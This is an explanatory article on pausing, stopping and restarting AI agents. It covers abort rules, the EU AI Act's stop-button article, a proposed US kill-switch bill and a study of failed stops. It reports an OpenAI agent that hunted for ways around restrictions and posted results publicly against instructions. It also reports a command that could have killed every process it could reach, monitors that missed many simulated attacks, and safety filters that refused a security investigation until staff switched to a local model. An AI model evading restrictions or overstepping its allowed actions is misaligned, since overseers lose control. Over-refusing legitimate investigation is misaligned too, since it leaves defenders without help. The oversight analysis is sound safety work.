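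The rule also rightly places the burden of proof on continuing rather than pausing. If a needless pause costs £5,000 in computing time and a break-in does £5 million of harm, staff should pause whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds about 0.1%. They can rarely rule out a break-in with that much confidence in half an hour, and in June they probably couldn't have, since the activity was real.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it designed that monitoring with hindsight. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. This would work like a lost-link timeout, but triggered by a person's failure to respond rather than a lost connection.

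Both measures depend on the monitor detecting a problem. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. Operators therefore also need limits on what an agent can reach, because these work even when a problem goes undetected.

### Restoring an agent after a pause

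OpenAI paused one agent and later brought it back. During limited internal use, the model, built to work alone for long periods, kept looking for ways around restrictions. In one case OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, and it spent an hour finding a way to submit them to a public project instead. Stopping an agent does not retract information it has already released. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

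OpenAI paused the deployment, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added the monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI knew of no serious breach of the safeguards in that time.

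This is a better basis for resuming than the passage of time, but the evidence is modest. OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases, and the model may not misbehave the same way twice. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but a drone tester would grade the failure by the damage it could have done.

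OpenAI published this account on the day it discovered that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Until then, its monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents and given less attention to research tests, and the safeguards on coding agents did not protect anyone from agents running elsewhere in the company.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This covers something like an override and an abort, but the article doesn't mention credentials, unfinished actions or learning.

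The rule does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on its purpose, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, so an agent that writes software isn't automatically included. The internal model behind most of the July intrusion would probably also have been exempt, because the Act excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

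Perez mainly objects that the Act requires a stop control but does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if the halt fails or was a mistake. Companies that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but the Act sets no conditions for restarting it.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Allwork.Space, the bill would require developers to be able to reduce a model's capabilities, cut off users, suspend risky uses or shut a system down. They would also have to preserve records, which matters because ending a process can destroy the evidence of what it did. Alex Goryachev (2026), a commentator, writes that the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order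 a shutdown after certain incidents, and that it was still with a House committee on 4 September.

The US government has already caused one shutdown without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The public model did not return worldwide until 1 July. A control that could stop just part of the service would have prevented most of that disruption.

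### Preparing for a stop that fails

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve and when to resume. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. These include deepfakes and fraud, so the figure doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail. Incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop them.

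He proposes a duty to keep a working stop control at every point where someone can halt an agent, including the cloud services it runs on, so that one company's failure doesn't leave the agent running. He also wants plans for when stopping fails or comes too late, with redundant channels and fallbacks that work without AI.

Two of his scenarios show why ordinary manual controls still matter. In one, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A knob on the oven would solve that. In the other, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, so the country needs stored water and staff who can run the plants by hand.

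Hugging Face also needed a fallback in July, when the safety filters on commercial providers' AI models blocked its requests to analyse the attack. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They advise other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.
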